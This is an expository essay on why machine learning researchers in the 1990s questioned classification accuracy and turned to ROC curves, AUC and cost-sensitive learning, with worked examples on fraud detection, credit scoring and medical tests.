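# The 1990s case against classification accuracy and the rise of AUC in machine learning

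## What accuracy, error costs and ROC curves measure

Classifiers are programs that sort cases into classes, such as fraudulent and honest or diseased and healthy. Researchers compare them by running them on test cases whose true class is already known. In the 1990s, machine learning researchers usually summarized the results by accuracy, the share of test cases labelled correctly. Several researchers argued that this was a poor way to compare induction algorithms, the procedures that learn a classifier from labelled examples. They pointed out that a classifier with high accuracy can still fail completely on a rare class, and that accuracy counts every error as equally harmful.

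The critics turned to the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of positive cases a classifier catches against its rate of false alarms, but they disagreed about how to use it. Bradley (1997), in *The Use of the Area Under the ROC Curve*, recommended replacing accuracy with a single number, the area under the curve (AUC). Provost and Fawcett (2001), in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, objected to single-number scores in general, including AUC. They recommended keeping the curves and drawing their convex hull, the outer boundary that contains every classifier that could be the best choice under some conditions.

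### Four counts and the measures built on them

A bank might have 10,000 card transactions, 100 of them fraudulent. Researchers conventionally call the class of interest the positive class, so the frauds are the positives and the 9,900 honest transactions are the negatives. The class distribution is the proportion of each, here 1% and 99%. When one class is this rare, researchers call it class imbalance.

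Suppose a classifier flags 380 transactions as fraudulent and 80 of them are frauds. A confusion matrix shows the number of transactions for each combination of true class and predicted class.

| | Fraudulent (100) | Honest (9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 true positives (TP) | 300 false positives (FP) |
| Not flagged | 20 false negatives (FN) | 9,600 true negatives (TN) |

Every measure in the next table is calculated from these four cells. For comparison, the table includes a rule that never flags anything. The costs are based on the bank losing $500 for each missed fraud and $10 for each false alarm.

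| Measure | Calculation | Rule that never flags | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | 99.0% | 96.8% |
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 0% | 80.0% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 0% | 3.0% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | undefined | 21.1% |
| Misclassification cost | FN × $500 + FP × $10 | $50,000 | $13,000 |

The true positive rate is also called sensitivity, hit rate or recall, depending on the field. Medical writers usually report specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate. Precision is the probability that an alarm is correct, which the two rates alone do not determine. In this example it is about one in five.

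The useless never-flag rule is more accurate than the classifier, which corrects 80 of the rule's mistakes but adds 300 of its own, for a net increase of 220 errors. A classifier can beat the never-flag rule on accuracy only if it catches more frauds than it raises false alarms, meaning its precision exceeds 50%. A bank might be happy with far lower precision.

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, explain the result by writing accuracy as an average of the true positive rate and the specificity, weighted by each class's share of the test data. For the bank, that is 0.01 × 80% + 0.99 × 97.0%, or 96.8%. Frauds have only one hundredth of the weight, so catching all of them instead of none would raise accuracy by just one percentage point. In a similar example from the same work, also with 100 positives among 10,000 cases, a screening model finds 80 of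 the positives but raises 495 false alarms. Its accuracy is 94.9%, against 99.0% for a rule that never predicts a positive.

The problem gets worse as the rare class gets rarer. Provost and Fawcett consider classes in a ratio of 999 to 1, where always predicting the common class yields 99.9% accuracy, which may be hard for an induction algorithm to beat. They write that ratios around 100 to 1 are common in fraud detection, and that ratios in other applications have exceeded a million to one.

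### Errors with different prices

The last row of the table shows that the classifier is cheaper than the never-flag rule, even though it is less accurate. The never-flag rule misses 100 frauds at $500 each, for a total of $50,000. The classifier misses 20, which cost $10,000, and its 300 false alarms add $3,000, for a total of $13,000. Because the classifier catches 80 frauds and raises 300 false alarms, it is cheaper whenever a missed fraud costs more than 3.75 times as much as a false alarm. At the assumed prices, a missed fraud costs 50 times as much.

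When the two kinds of error have equal costs, minimising total cost means minimising the number of errors, which is the same as maximising accuracy. Provost and Fawcett doubt that the two costs are ever equal. They give the example of mushroom picking, where calling a poisonous mushroom edible is far worse than throwing away an edible one.

To report cost, a researcher has to know what each kind of error costs, but Bradley observes that "we rarely know what the individual misclassification costs actually are". The bank may have a fair idea of what it loses to an average fraud but almost none of what it loses by annoying a customer. A researcher testing a general-purpose learning algorithm knows even less, because they have no particular use in mind. Class proportions are also uncertain, since the share of frauds in next year's transactions may differ from the share in the test data. A classifier's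 operating conditions are the costs and class distribution under which someone will use it. ROC curves appealed to researchers because they could draw them without knowing these conditions.

### From scores to a curve

Many classifiers give each case a score that rises with the evidence that the case is positive. Cases that score at or above a threshold are classified as positive, and the rest as negative. The bank's 80 caught frauds and 300 false alarms come from one threshold. With a lower threshold, the classifier would flag more transactions, catching more frauds but raising more false alarms. A higher threshold would reduce both. A single confusion matrix doesn't show how sensitivity and specificity would change at other thresholds. Bradley points out that, starting from a given pair of rates, it may or may not be possible to gain a little sensitivity with almost no loss of specificity.

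The ROC curve shows the true and false positive rates at every threshold. Suppose three positives have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four negatives have scores of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The efficient procedure, which Fawcett (2003) sets out for data-mining researchers in *ROC Graphs*, is to sort the cases from the highest score to the lowest and lower the threshold past one case at a time. Each of the three positives adds one third to the true positive rate, and each of the four negatives adds one quarter to the false positive rate.

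| Threshold | Case newly flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.9 | none | 0 | 0 | 4/7 |
| 0.9 | positive | 1/3 | 0 | 5/7 |
| 0.7 | negative | 1/3 | 1/4 | 4/7 |
| 0.6 | positive | 2/3 | 1/4 | 5/7 |
| 0.5 | negative | 2/3 | 1/2 | 4/7 |
| 0.4 | positive | 1 | 1/2 | 5/7 |
| 0.3 | negative | 1 | 3/4 | 4/7 |
| 0.2 | negative | 1 | 1 | 3/7 |

An ROC plot shows each row as a point, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. Joining the points in order makes a staircase from the bottom left corner to the top right. It goes up one step for every positive on the list and right one step for every negative. With thousands of cases, the steps are too small to see and the staircase looks like a curve.

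A classifier that never raises an alarm, like the bank's useless rule, sits at the bottom left corner of the plot, and one that flags every case sits at the top right. A perfect classifier, which catches every positive and raises no false alarms, sits at the top left. Random guessing falls on the diagonal between the bottom left and the top right, since a program that flags 90% of cases at random will flag about 90% of the positives and 90% of the negatives. The bank's classifier, with a false positive rate of 0.03 and a true positive rate of 0.80, lies well above that line.

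In the accuracy column, three thresholds tie for the best result, with five of seven cases correct, but they make different mistakes. At 0.9 the classifier misses two positives and raises no false alarms. At 0.6 it makes one error of each kind. At 0.4 it misses no positives and raises two false alarms. The best choice among them depends on how serious a missed positive is compared with a false alarm.

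### The area as a count of pairs

AUC summarizes the staircase as one number, the area under it. A perfect classifier has an area of 1, and random guessing has an expected area of 0.5. For the seven cases, the area is easiest to add up in vertical strips, one for each rightward step. The four strips are each 1/4 wide, and their heights of 1/3, 2/3, 1 and 1 sum to 3, so the total area is 3/4, or 0.75.

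The same number is the fraction of positive-negative pairs in which the positive has the higher score. The three positives and four negatives make twelve pairs. The positive at 0.9 outscores all four negatives, the one at 0.6 outscores three, and the one at 0.4 outscores two. That is nine pairs out of twelve, or 0.75.

Each strip under the curve belongs to one negative case. Its height is the share of positives already passed in the walk down the list, which is the share that score above that negative. The area is the average of these heights over all the negatives, so it equals the share of correctly ordered pairs. AUC is therefore the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative.

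A tied pair counts as half. If the positive at 0.4 had scored 0.5, tying it with one of the negatives, the threshold would pass both cases at once and the curve would rise diagonally across that strip. The pair count would be 9.5 out of 12, or 0.79, which is also the area under the curve.

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, illustrated this with medical data. One reader had rated the CT scans of 109 patients on a five-point scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. Fifty-one patients had disease and 58 did not, which makes 2,958 pairs of one patient with disease and one without. The reader's ratings put 2,487 pairs in the right order and 161 in the wrong order, and tied on the remaining 310. If each tie counts as half a correct pair, the proportion in the right order is 0.893, which is exactly the area under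 the ROC curve formed by joining the reader's points with straight lines. This equivalence does not depend on how the scores are distributed within either group, so it holds for both a radiologist's ratings and a neural network's outputs.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. Fawcett gives an example with ten cases scored by a naive Bayes classifier. All six positives score above 0.999, and the four negatives score between 0.45 and 0.68. Every positive outranks every negative, so the AUC is 1, the maximum. But at the usual threshold of 0.5, two negatives are classified as positive and accuracy is only 80%. Any threshold between 0.68 and 0.999 would classify all ten cases correctly, so whether the errors count as a fault in the classifier depends on whether its user can move the threshold.

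Two classifiers can also have the same AUC but suit different uses. Suppose a second classifier ranks the same seven cases with two positives first, then three negatives, then the last positive, then the last negative. It too orders nine pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.75. Someone who could tolerate no false alarms would choose the second classifier, because it catches two positives before its first mistake and the original catches only one. The original would be better for someone who had to catch every positive, since it does so with two false alarms rather than three. The two ROC curves cross, so comparing their areas is not enough to choose between the classifiers. One classifier would be a safe choice for all costs and class proportions only if its curve were nowhere below the other's, a relation known as dominance.

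### Why class proportions leave the curve alone

If every negative case in the seven-case example appeared twice, there would be eight negatives, two at each of the old scores. At each threshold, the share of positives flagged would stay the same. The number of negatives flagged would double, but so would the total number of negatives, so the false positive rate would not change either. The ROC curve would therefore be the same. The number of correctly ordered pairs would double from 9 to 18 and the total number of pairs from 12 to 24, so the AUC would still be 0.75.

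Accuracy and precision do change. The three thresholds that tied at 5/7 now have accuracies of 9/11 (at 0.9), 8/11 (at 0.6) and 7/11 (at 0.4). A researcher choosing by accuracy would now pick 0.9, the most cautious setting, although the classifier is the same. At 0.6, precision drops from 2/3 to 1/2. For the bank, doubling the honest transactions would double the false alarms to 600 and cut precision from 21.1% to 11.8%, while the accuracy of the never-flag rule would rise to 99.5%.

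In the confusion matrix, the true positive rate uses only the column of frauds, and the false positive rate uses only the column of honest transactions. Enlarging one column therefore doesn't change the other column's rate, and the enlarged column's rate stays the same if both of its cells grow in proportion. Accuracy and precision use numbers from both columns, as Fawcett notes, so they change with the class balance. In *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, Prati and Johari (2026) state the general rule that a measure computed from the confusion matrix is unaffected by changes in class proportions if and only if it depends on the true positive rate and the specificity alone.

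The ROC curve stays the same when class proportions change only if each class keeps the same distribution of scores. Changing the proportions by copying existing cases guarantees this. In real populations it is an assumption, and it is more reasonable in some settings than in others. An epidemic can make a disease more common without changing how the disease appears on a test. But if fraud increases because criminals have found a new method that the classifier scores poorly, the ROC curve will change.

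Even when the score distributions within each class stay the same, users' experience of a classifier can change a lot while its AUC does not. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) compares two groups of patients with identical score distributions within each class. Both groups have 100 positives, but one has 100 negatives and the other has 1,900. In both groups, AUC is 0.934, and at the same threshold the classifier catches 68% of the positives with a false positive rate of 4%. However, 94.4% of its alarms are correct in the balanced group, compared with 47.2% in the other.

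## Two habits of evaluation before the dispute: ROC curves in medicine, accuracy in machine learning

Engineers and psychologists were drawing ROC curves more than thirty years before machine learning researchers took an interest in them. The problem for psychologists was that when someone listens for a faint tone against background noise, the share of correct answers depends on the listener's caution as well as hearing. A listener who says "yes" readily will catch more of the real tones than a cautious listener with equally good ears, but will also raise more false alarms by reporting tones that aren't there.

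### Separating skill from caution

Swets (1986), in *Indices of Discrimination or Diagnostic Accuracy*, credits the ROC graph to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who designed it in 1954 as part of a mathematical theory of detecting signals in noise. In this theory, an observer receives evidence on each trial, and its strength varies. Evidence from a signal plus noise is stronger on average than evidence from noise alone, but the two ranges overlap. The observer reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a chosen criterion, which works like a classifier's threshold.

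In the simplest version of the theory, both ranges follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation. The observer's skill is the distance between the two means, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = (mean with signal − mean with noise alone) / standard deviation

Suppose an observer has a d′ of 2 and a signal is present on half the trials. With the criterion halfway between the means, the observer catches 84% of the signals, raises false alarms on 16% of the noise trials and gets 84% of all trials right. If the same observer becomes more cautious and allows only 5% false alarms, they catch 64% of the signals and get 79% of all trials right. The observer's skill hasn't changed, so both results lie on the same ROC curve. If only one trial in ten contained a signal, the cautious criterion would give more correct answers, 92% against 84%.

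In theory, the best criterion depends on how often signals occur and on the costs and benefits of each outcome. The Neyman-Pearson criterion, which the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson introduced in 1933, can be used without knowing either. The user sets the highest acceptable false alarm rate and chooses the rule that catches the most signals within that limit. The user first calculates how many times more likely each possible observation is with a signal than without one, then classifies observations as signals, starting with the highest ratios, until the false alarm rate reaches the limit. No other order catches more signals within the same limit.

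To compare systems on an ROC graph, the user draws a vertical line at the permitted false alarm rate and chooses the system whose curve is highest there. At a limit of 5%, an observer with a d′ of 2 catches 64% of the signals and one with a d′ of 1 catches 26%. The user never has to put a number on how bad an error is, although choosing a limit of 5% rather than 1% still involves a judgement about how much false alarms matter.

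David Green and John Swets set out the theory for psychologists in their 1966 book *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*. According to Hanley and McNeil, Green and Swets also showed that the area under the ROC curve equals the share of correct answers in an experiment with paired samples. On each trial the observer gets one sample with a signal and one without, and has to say which is which. A general readiness to say "yes" does not help here, because the observer has to choose between the two samples. AUC is interpreted through the same comparison of pairs.

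### What percent correct assumes

As early as 1884, J. P. Finley used percent correct to judge tornado forecasts. A year later G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster with no skill could be right as often as the more common outcome occurred. Swets later objected more generally that there is "no model-free approach" to such data, because every measure of skill implies something about how observers make their decisions.

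He tested a measure by plotting all the combinations of true and false positive rates that receive the same value on it. An observer who changes only their caution moves along an ROC curve. If the plotted line has a different shape from that curve, the observer's score will change even though their skill hasn't.

For accuracy, the line comes from the weighted average in the previous section. With s for the share of positive cases, h for the true positive rate and f for the false positive rate, it is

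accuracy = s × h + (1 − s) × (1 − f)

At a fixed accuracy, this is a straight line with a slope of (1 − s)/s. Swets worked out several points for an accuracy of 70%:

| Share of positive cases | True positive rate if the false positive rate is 10% | True positive rate if the false positive rate is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 75% | 63% | 73% |

In the first row, a classifier that flags 10% of both classes, which is no better than chance, has the same accuracy as one that flags every positive and 40% of the negatives.

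Straight lines would be the correct shape for an ROC curve if observers were certain about some cases and guessed blindly about the rest. With both classes equally common, each extra percentage point of hits when they guessed would bring an extra percentage point of false alarms. Swets called this a threshold model, one in which evidence comes in only a few distinguishable states. He thought it was wrong because evidence usually varies continuously and observers can place their criterion anywhere along it.

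Swets (1986), in *Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks*, collected ROC curves from experiments on vision, memory for words and smells, and pigeons pecking at coloured lights. He added curves from medical imaging, weather forecasting, information retrieval, aptitude testing and lie detection. He plotted them all on axes rescaled so that normal distributions produce straight lines. The curves were close to straight, with slopes mostly between 0.5 and 1.5, whereas the threshold models predicted pronounced bends. Swets chose psychological experiments with little scatter and judged some of the fits by eye, but he knew of no data that supported a different shape.

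He recommended measuring the area under a curve fitted on these rescaled axes. Joining the observed points with straight segments was an alternative, but the resulting area depended more on where the points happened to fall. He also wanted at least four observed points. A classifier that outputs only class labels provides one, and joining that point to the corners of the graph gives an area equal to the average of the true positive rate and specificity. That measure implies the same threshold model as accuracy when the classes are equally common.

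### ROC curves in radiology

Radiologists had a similar problem to the psychologists, since two doctors reading the same scans can differ in how readily they call something abnormal. In a 1979 comparison that Swets describes, six specialists in CT and six in radionuclide scanning interpreted images of 136 patients, 84 with brain lesions and 52 without. They rated the probability of an abnormality on a five-point scale. The researchers could then treat each boundary between ratings as a separate threshold and draw an ROC curve without asking the radiologists to reread the scans at different levels of caution.

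Hanley and McNeil wrote in 1982 that ROC curves had become increasingly popular in radiology over the previous few years, but that most researchers judged them by eye. The standard methods for calculating the area under a curve and its margin of error required a specialised computer program, and their assumption of normal distributions led some investigators to doubt the whole approach. Hanley and McNeil offered a simpler method, based on Donald Bamber's finding that the area equals the Wilcoxon statistic, a standard measure of whether values in one group tend to exceed those in another.

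The margin of error is less obvious than it looks. The 2,958 pairs in their CT example were not independent observations, because each of the 109 patients appeared in many of them. With A for the area, and n₊ and n₋ for the numbers of positive and negative cases, the standard error is

SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (n₊ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₋ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₊ × n₋)}

Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both rank above one random negative, and Q₂ is the probability that one random positive ranks above two random negatives. In the CT example these were 0.818 and 0.831. The area of 0.893 therefore had a standard error of 0.032 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.83 to 0.96. A fitted normal model gave a slightly larger area, 0.911, and a standard error of 0.030. Researchers could also use the formula to work out in advance how many patients they needed.

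In 1988, Swets took the case for ROC analysis to a wider scientific audience in *Science*. In clinical chemistry, Zweig and Campbell's *Receiver-operating characteristic (ROC) plots* (1993) called the plots a fundamental tool for evaluating laboratory tests. The paper used "accuracy" to mean a test's ability to separate clinically relevant groups of patients, and distinguished it from the test's practical value. In machine learning, the same word meant the share of correct labels at one threshold.

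### Spackman's proposal in 1989

Kent Spackman, who had published on machine learning for biomedical problems, tried to bring the two fields together in a four-page conference paper, *Signal Detection Theory* (Spackman, 1989). He proposed using ROC curves to evaluate and compare what programs learn from examples. He had tried them on connectionist models (neural networks), genetic search (which improves a population of candidate solutions by mixing and altering them), and symbolic programs that learn explicit descriptions. These methods represent what they learn in very different ways, so a common basis for comparison would have been useful.

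Few researchers seem to have followed him. ML Anthology, an online archive of machine learning papers, lists three conference papers by Spackman, and the last, from 1990, is about learning rules with genetic algorithms. Almost twenty years after Spackman's proposal, Japkowicz, in *Classifier Evaluation*, credited a 1998 paper by Provost, Fawcett and Ron Kohavi with introducing ROC analysis to machine learning, without mentioning him. The omission suggests that even a specialist in evaluation did not associate the idea with him, though it is only indirect evidence of his influence.

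### Shared data and tables of error rates

Machine learning researchers, meanwhile, compared classifiers by their accuracy on shared data sets. The University of California, Irvine (UCI) kept a public repository of these, so anyone with a new algorithm could test it on the same cases as its rivals. Salzberg (1997) reported in *On Comparing Classifiers* that the repository held more than 100 data sets. Researchers commonly ran two or more classifiers on a selection of them and reported any statistically significant difference in accuracy as evidence that one algorithm was better. Robert Holte had found as many as 75 different published accuracy figures for some data sets.

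Statlog, a large European comparison from the early 1990s, produced tables of the same kind. The tables Włodzisław Duch collects in *Statlog Datasets* list more than twenty algorithms, mostly by error rate. Such tables can be informative for handwritten or printed characters, because no class dominates. For the 26 letters of the alphabet, the best algorithm had an error rate of 6.4% and the worst 59.4%, compared with 96% for a default rule that ignored the attributes.

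The table for a credit management data set with two classes is harder to interpret. The default rule had an error rate of 4.7%. The decision tree program C4.5 scored 4.6%, and a nearest-neighbour method, which classifies each case by the most similar training cases, scored 8.8%. Neither algorithm's error rate measures how many of the rare cases it identified.

### Why accuracy suited machine learning

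Salzberg documents how shared data encouraged these comparisons but does not explain why researchers scored them by accuracy, so much of the explanation has to be inferred.

Researchers testing general-purpose algorithms may have relied on accuracy partly because they rarely knew the costs of different errors. Among the data sets in Duch's tables, only heart disease and German credit came with costs. Igor Kononenko and Ivan Bratko proposed an alternative measure in 1991, but Japkowicz suggests that few people adopted it because it required costs and class frequencies that they could not estimate well.

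ROC curves do not require costs, so missing costs explain why researchers did not report expected cost but not why they neglected ROC curves. A more likely obstacle is that an ordinary ROC curve compares only two classes. Seven of the eleven data sets in Duch's tables have more than two, including the letters, with 26, and a set of chromosomes, with 24. Accuracy works the same way for any number of classes, and one column of accuracies can cover a whole collection of data sets.

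Researchers also commonly defined a classifier as something that outputs a label. Without a score, there is no threshold to vary, so the classifier gives only one point on an ROC plot. Psychologists had needed to separate skill from caution because their observers visibly changed their criterion, but a program that printed the same labels every time gave its user less reason to think about a criterion.

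Learning theory probably reinforced the habit. In the framework Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, an algorithm succeeds if it very probably finds a rule with a low error rate. The basic version of the theory counts every mistake equally, as accuracy does. Accuracy was also convenient statistically, because each prediction is either right or wrong and textbook formulas for proportions apply.

### Better estimates of the same number

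Some of the most careful work on evaluation in the 1990s was about how to estimate accuracy. Statisticians such as Efron (1983), in *Estimating the Error Rate of a Prediction Rule*, had already studied the problem, but machine learning researchers needed practical advice for their own data. In *A Study of Cross-Validation and Bootstrap for Accuracy Estimation and Model Selection*, Kohavi (1995) tested the main methods in over half a million runs of C4.5 and naive Bayes.

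In cross-validation, the researcher divides the data into equal parts, called folds, trains the algorithm on all but one, tests it on the remaining fold, and repeats this for each fold. The bootstrap instead draws random training samples with replacement, so some cases appear several times and others are left over for testing. Kohavi used six real data sets from UCI and one with random labels. He compared each method's estimate from a small sample with the accuracy measured on the rest of the data, averaged over 500 random samples.

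Cross-validation and the bootstrap can both give badly wrong estimates of accuracy. Fisher's iris data set has 50 flowers from each of three species, so a rule that always predicts the most common species in its training data should be right a third of the time. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds back a single flower at a time, estimates its accuracy at 0%. Removing a flower leaves 49 of its species and 50 of each of the others, so the rule always predicts the wrong species. A popular version of the bootstrap overestimates accuracy when an algorithm memorises its training data. If two equally common labels are random, the true accuracy is 50%, but the method adds 0.632 × 50% to 0.368 × 100%, the accuracy on the training data, which gives 68.4%.

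Kohavi recommended ten-fold cross-validation with the same class proportions in each fold, even for researchers with enough computing power to use more folds. He stated that he weighted all errors equally and that the methods would extend easily to other ways of scoring errors. Three years later he co-wrote a paper arguing against accuracy.

Salzberg's criticism was about what researchers concluded from their accuracy figures. He described a study that compared fourteen variations of algorithms with a default classifier on eleven data sets, for 154 tests in all. The researchers accepted a difference as significant if it had less than a 5% probability of arising by chance. If none of the algorithms had really differed from the default, they could still have expected 154 × 0.05, or about eight, significant results. Treating the tests as independent, the probability of at least one false finding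 was

1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁵⁴ = 99.96%

To bring that down to 5%, each test would have needed a significance level of about 0.0003. The real situation was worse, because the tests shared data and researchers often adjusted their algorithms repeatedly before reporting a result. Salzberg cites a survey by Arthur Flexer in which only 3 of 43 neural network studies in leading journals used separate data for this tuning.

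Salzberg objected that such studies looked only at overall accuracy, because this ignored which algorithm was right on which case. He recommended counting the cases where exactly one of the two algorithms was correct. If there were 50 such cases and algorithm A was right on 35 of them, a result at least this lopsided in either direction would have a probability of only 0.0064 if the algorithms were equally accurate. His procedure kept tuning separate from testing and corrected for multiple comparisons, but it still measured accuracy.

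In *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, Dietterich (1998) set out nine statistical questions that arise in machine learning, all of them about estimating accuracy or finding the more accurate classifier or algorithm. One of his examples was a medical instrument for classifying blood cells, whose makers would want the most accurate classifier available. He then ran five statistical tests on simulated and real data to see how often they detected differences that did not exist.

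Two widely used tests did so often enough in some situations that he said nobody should use them. One was a t-test, a standard test for a difference in averages, applied to repeated random splits of the data. For algorithms that took too much computation to run more than once, he recommended McNemar's test, which uses the same counts of disagreements as Salzberg's test. For algorithms that took less computation, he preferred a new test based on five repetitions of two-fold cross-validation, because it also measured how much the results varied with the training data.

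Dietterich assumed two classes for simplicity, and explained that this made no difference because he was concerned only with whether each case was classified correctly. He mentioned that researchers could ask the same questions about log loss, which measures how good a classifier's probability estimates are, but he knew of no statistical work on this.

A valid statistical test comparing two classifiers' accuracy can still miss a difference that matters to the user. In the bank example, the rule that never flags a transaction makes 100 errors, all missed frauds. Another classifier might catch all 100 frauds but raise 100 false alarms. Each is right on 100 cases that the other gets wrong, so McNemar's test finds no evidence of a difference in accuracy. However, the first classifier's errors cost the bank $50,000, while the second's cost $1,000.

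## Unequal error costs and the rise of cost-sensitive learning, 1984 to 2001

Methods that accounted for unequal error costs already existed when machine learning researchers were refining their estimates of accuracy. In 1984, *Classification and Regression Trees*, by Leo Breiman, Jerome Friedman, Richard Olshen and Charles Stone, described two ways of building unequal costs into a decision tree, a branching series of questions about a case that leads to a label.

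During the 1990s, machine learning researchers developed this into a field called cost-sensitive learning, which aims to minimise expected cost instead of the number of errors. In *A Survey of Cost-Sensitive Decision Tree Induction Algorithms*, Lomax and Vadera later identified more than 50 such algorithms for decision trees alone. Turney (1995) pointed out in *Cost-Sensitive Classification* that an algorithm that handles error costs has an advantage over one that maximises accuracy only when those costs differ.

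### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a classifier estimates that a case has probability p of being positive. Calling it positive is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and calling it negative is a mistake with probability p. With c(FP) and c(FN) for the costs of a false positive and a false negative, the expected costs are

calling it positive: (1 − p) × c(FP)

calling it negative: p × c(FN)

Positive is the cheaper label when (1 − p) × c(FP) is less than p × c(FN), which rearranges to

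p > c(FP) / [c(FP) + c(FN)]

The Statlog project supplied costs of 1 and 5 with its German credit data, which describe people applying to a bank for loans.

| | Would default | Would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Bank refuses | 0 | 1 |
| Bank lends | 5 | 0 |

If defaulters are the positive class, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 5), or about 17%. The bank should therefore refuse an applicant with a 20% probability of defaulting, even though four in five such applicants repay. Refusing has an expected cost of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, compared with 0.2 × 5 = 1 for lending. If the costs were reversed, the threshold would be 5/6. With equal costs it is 1/2, which algorithms designed to maximise accuracy implicitly use.

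The data set has 700 applicants who repaid and 300 who did not. Lending to everyone is 70% accurate and costs 1,500, while refusing everyone is 30% accurate but costs 700.

### Making the expensive class more common

An error that costs 5 adds as much to the total cost as five errors that cost 1 each. If the German credit data contained five copies of every defaulter and all errors cost 1, lending to everyone would still cost 1,500 and refusing everyone would still cost 700. The total cost of any other classifier would also stay the same, so an algorithm that minimises errors on the enlarged data also minimises cost on the original data.

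Breiman and his colleagues used this equivalence in 1984 by adjusting the class proportions, or priors, that their algorithm worked with. Each class's share is multiplied by the cost of misclassifying it, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. For the defaulters, who make up 30% of the applicants, this gives

(5 × 0.3) / (5 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.7) = 68%

Another option is to remove cases from the cheaper class. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved a general formula for this. If an algorithm uses the threshold p₀ and its user wants the threshold p*, the user should multiply the number of negative training cases by

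[p* / (1 − p*)] × [(1 − p₀) / p₀]

If a standard algorithm uses a threshold of 1/2 and the bank wants 1/6, the factor is 1/5. The bank would keep 140 of the 700 good customers, and defaulters would again make up 68% of the data. Among applicants at the 1/6 threshold, five repay for every one who defaults. Removing four fifths of the good customers leaves equal numbers of repayers and defaulters in this group, so the algorithm estimates their probability of default as 1/2.

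The equivalence defines the ideal classifier, but a real algorithm may not find it. Elkan argued that changing the class proportions has little effect on how standard algorithms learn. A naive Bayes classifier models each class separately, so the change affects only its estimate of how common each class is. Decision trees choose much the same questions as before, but they are far more sensitive at the pruning stage, when the algorithm removes branches that seem to fit accidents of the training data. If one class is rare, C4.5 often prunes the whole tree to a single leaf that assigns every case to the common class.

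### Do cost-sensitive trees cost less?

Pazzani, Merz and colleagues (1994), in *Reducing Misclassification Costs*, compared several ways of learning with unequal costs. Most of the costs were their own assumptions. In a slide from their talk, *Additional Domains from UCI Archive*, mistaking a poisonous mushroom for an edible one cost ten times as much as the reverse, and mistaking a diabetic for a healthy person cost twice as much. For heart disease, which had five grades, the cost rose with the distance between the true and predicted grades.

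For decision trees, they compared four ways of choosing the question at each branch. Another slide, *Decision Tree Test Selection Metrics*, lists two that ignored costs and measured only how well a question separated the classes, along with Breiman's altered priors and a method that chose the question with the lowest immediate misclassification cost. Trees grown with one of Breiman's cost-sensitive methods did not always have lower costs on new cases than trees grown without cost information.

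Pazzani and colleagues also introduced Reduced Cost Ordering, an algorithm that arranges rules into a list in which the first rule to match a case decides its label. To avoid overfitting, they added shortened versions of each rule to the pool, because the last conditions in a rule were the least reliable. However, they concluded in the talk that a Bayesian classifier gave the best results when its assumptions held. A Bayesian classifier estimates probabilities, so its user can apply the cost threshold afterwards.

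Ting's *Inducing Cost-Sensitive Trees via Instance Weighting* (1998) challenged the negative finding. Ting gave each training case a weight proportional to the cost of misclassifying it, then ran C4.5 as usual. On twelve data sets with two classes, the weighted version had 38% lower costs on average than ordinary C4.5 and made 65% fewer expensive errors. It also made 41% more errors in total, so ordinary C4.5 would have looked better on accuracy despite its higher costs. On ten data sets with more than two classes, costs fell by only 2% on average, which Ting blamed on having to reduce a table of costs to one weight per class.

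Ting's weights applied to pruning as well as growing, which seems to have been important. When he adjusted the class proportions for growing the tree but pruned it with the original weights, costs were much higher. Drummond and Holte, in *Exploiting the Cost (In)sensitivity of Decision Tree Splitting Criteria*, later found that splitting criteria that were relatively insensitive to costs did as well as or better than cost-sensitive ones. The two results are compatible if most of Ting's reduction in costs came from pruning and from the labels on the leaves. They also suggest why Pazzani's group gained so little from changing how trees grew.

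Catlett (1995), in *Tailoring Rulesets to Misclassification Costs*, modified C4.5 to accept unequal costs and then varied them to produce a range of classifiers, using a simulated version of blackjack as his example. Changing the cost setting could move the share of cases assigned to a class across its full range, although the results varied considerably, particularly for rules. He recommended choosing the setting by cross-validation. Exploring a range of classifiers could also produce clearer rules than the standard program, even for someone with no particular costs in mind. A hospital-admissions paper from the 1990s, *The use of misclassification costs to learn rule based decision support models*, described the outcome of varying costs as "a ROC-like curve". Researchers could trace the possible trade-offs by varying the cost ratio, much as they could by varying the threshold of a classifier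 that gives scores.

### When information also costs money

Medical tests cost money too, so a doctor has to decide which ones are worth ordering. A $10 test is pointless if the worst misdiagnosis costs $5, but may be worthwhile if a misdiagnosis costs $10,000. Turney designed an algorithm called ICET to minimise the combined cost of tests and errors. It used a genetic algorithm to try 1,000 settings of a tree-building program and kept the one whose tree had the lowest average cost.

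He compared ICET with C4.5 and three algorithms that considered test costs but ignored error costs. The comparison used five medical data sets, test prices based on information from the Ontario Ministry of Health, and penalties of $10 to $10,000 per error. He expressed costs as a percentage of what it would cost to order every test and always guess the most common class. ICET averaged 49%, compared with 58% to 61% for the other cost-sensitive algorithms and 77% for C4.5. When errors cost no more than $100, so that test prices mattered more, ICET averaged 29% and C4.5 averaged 82%. An average run took 23 minutes for ICET and two seconds for C4.5.

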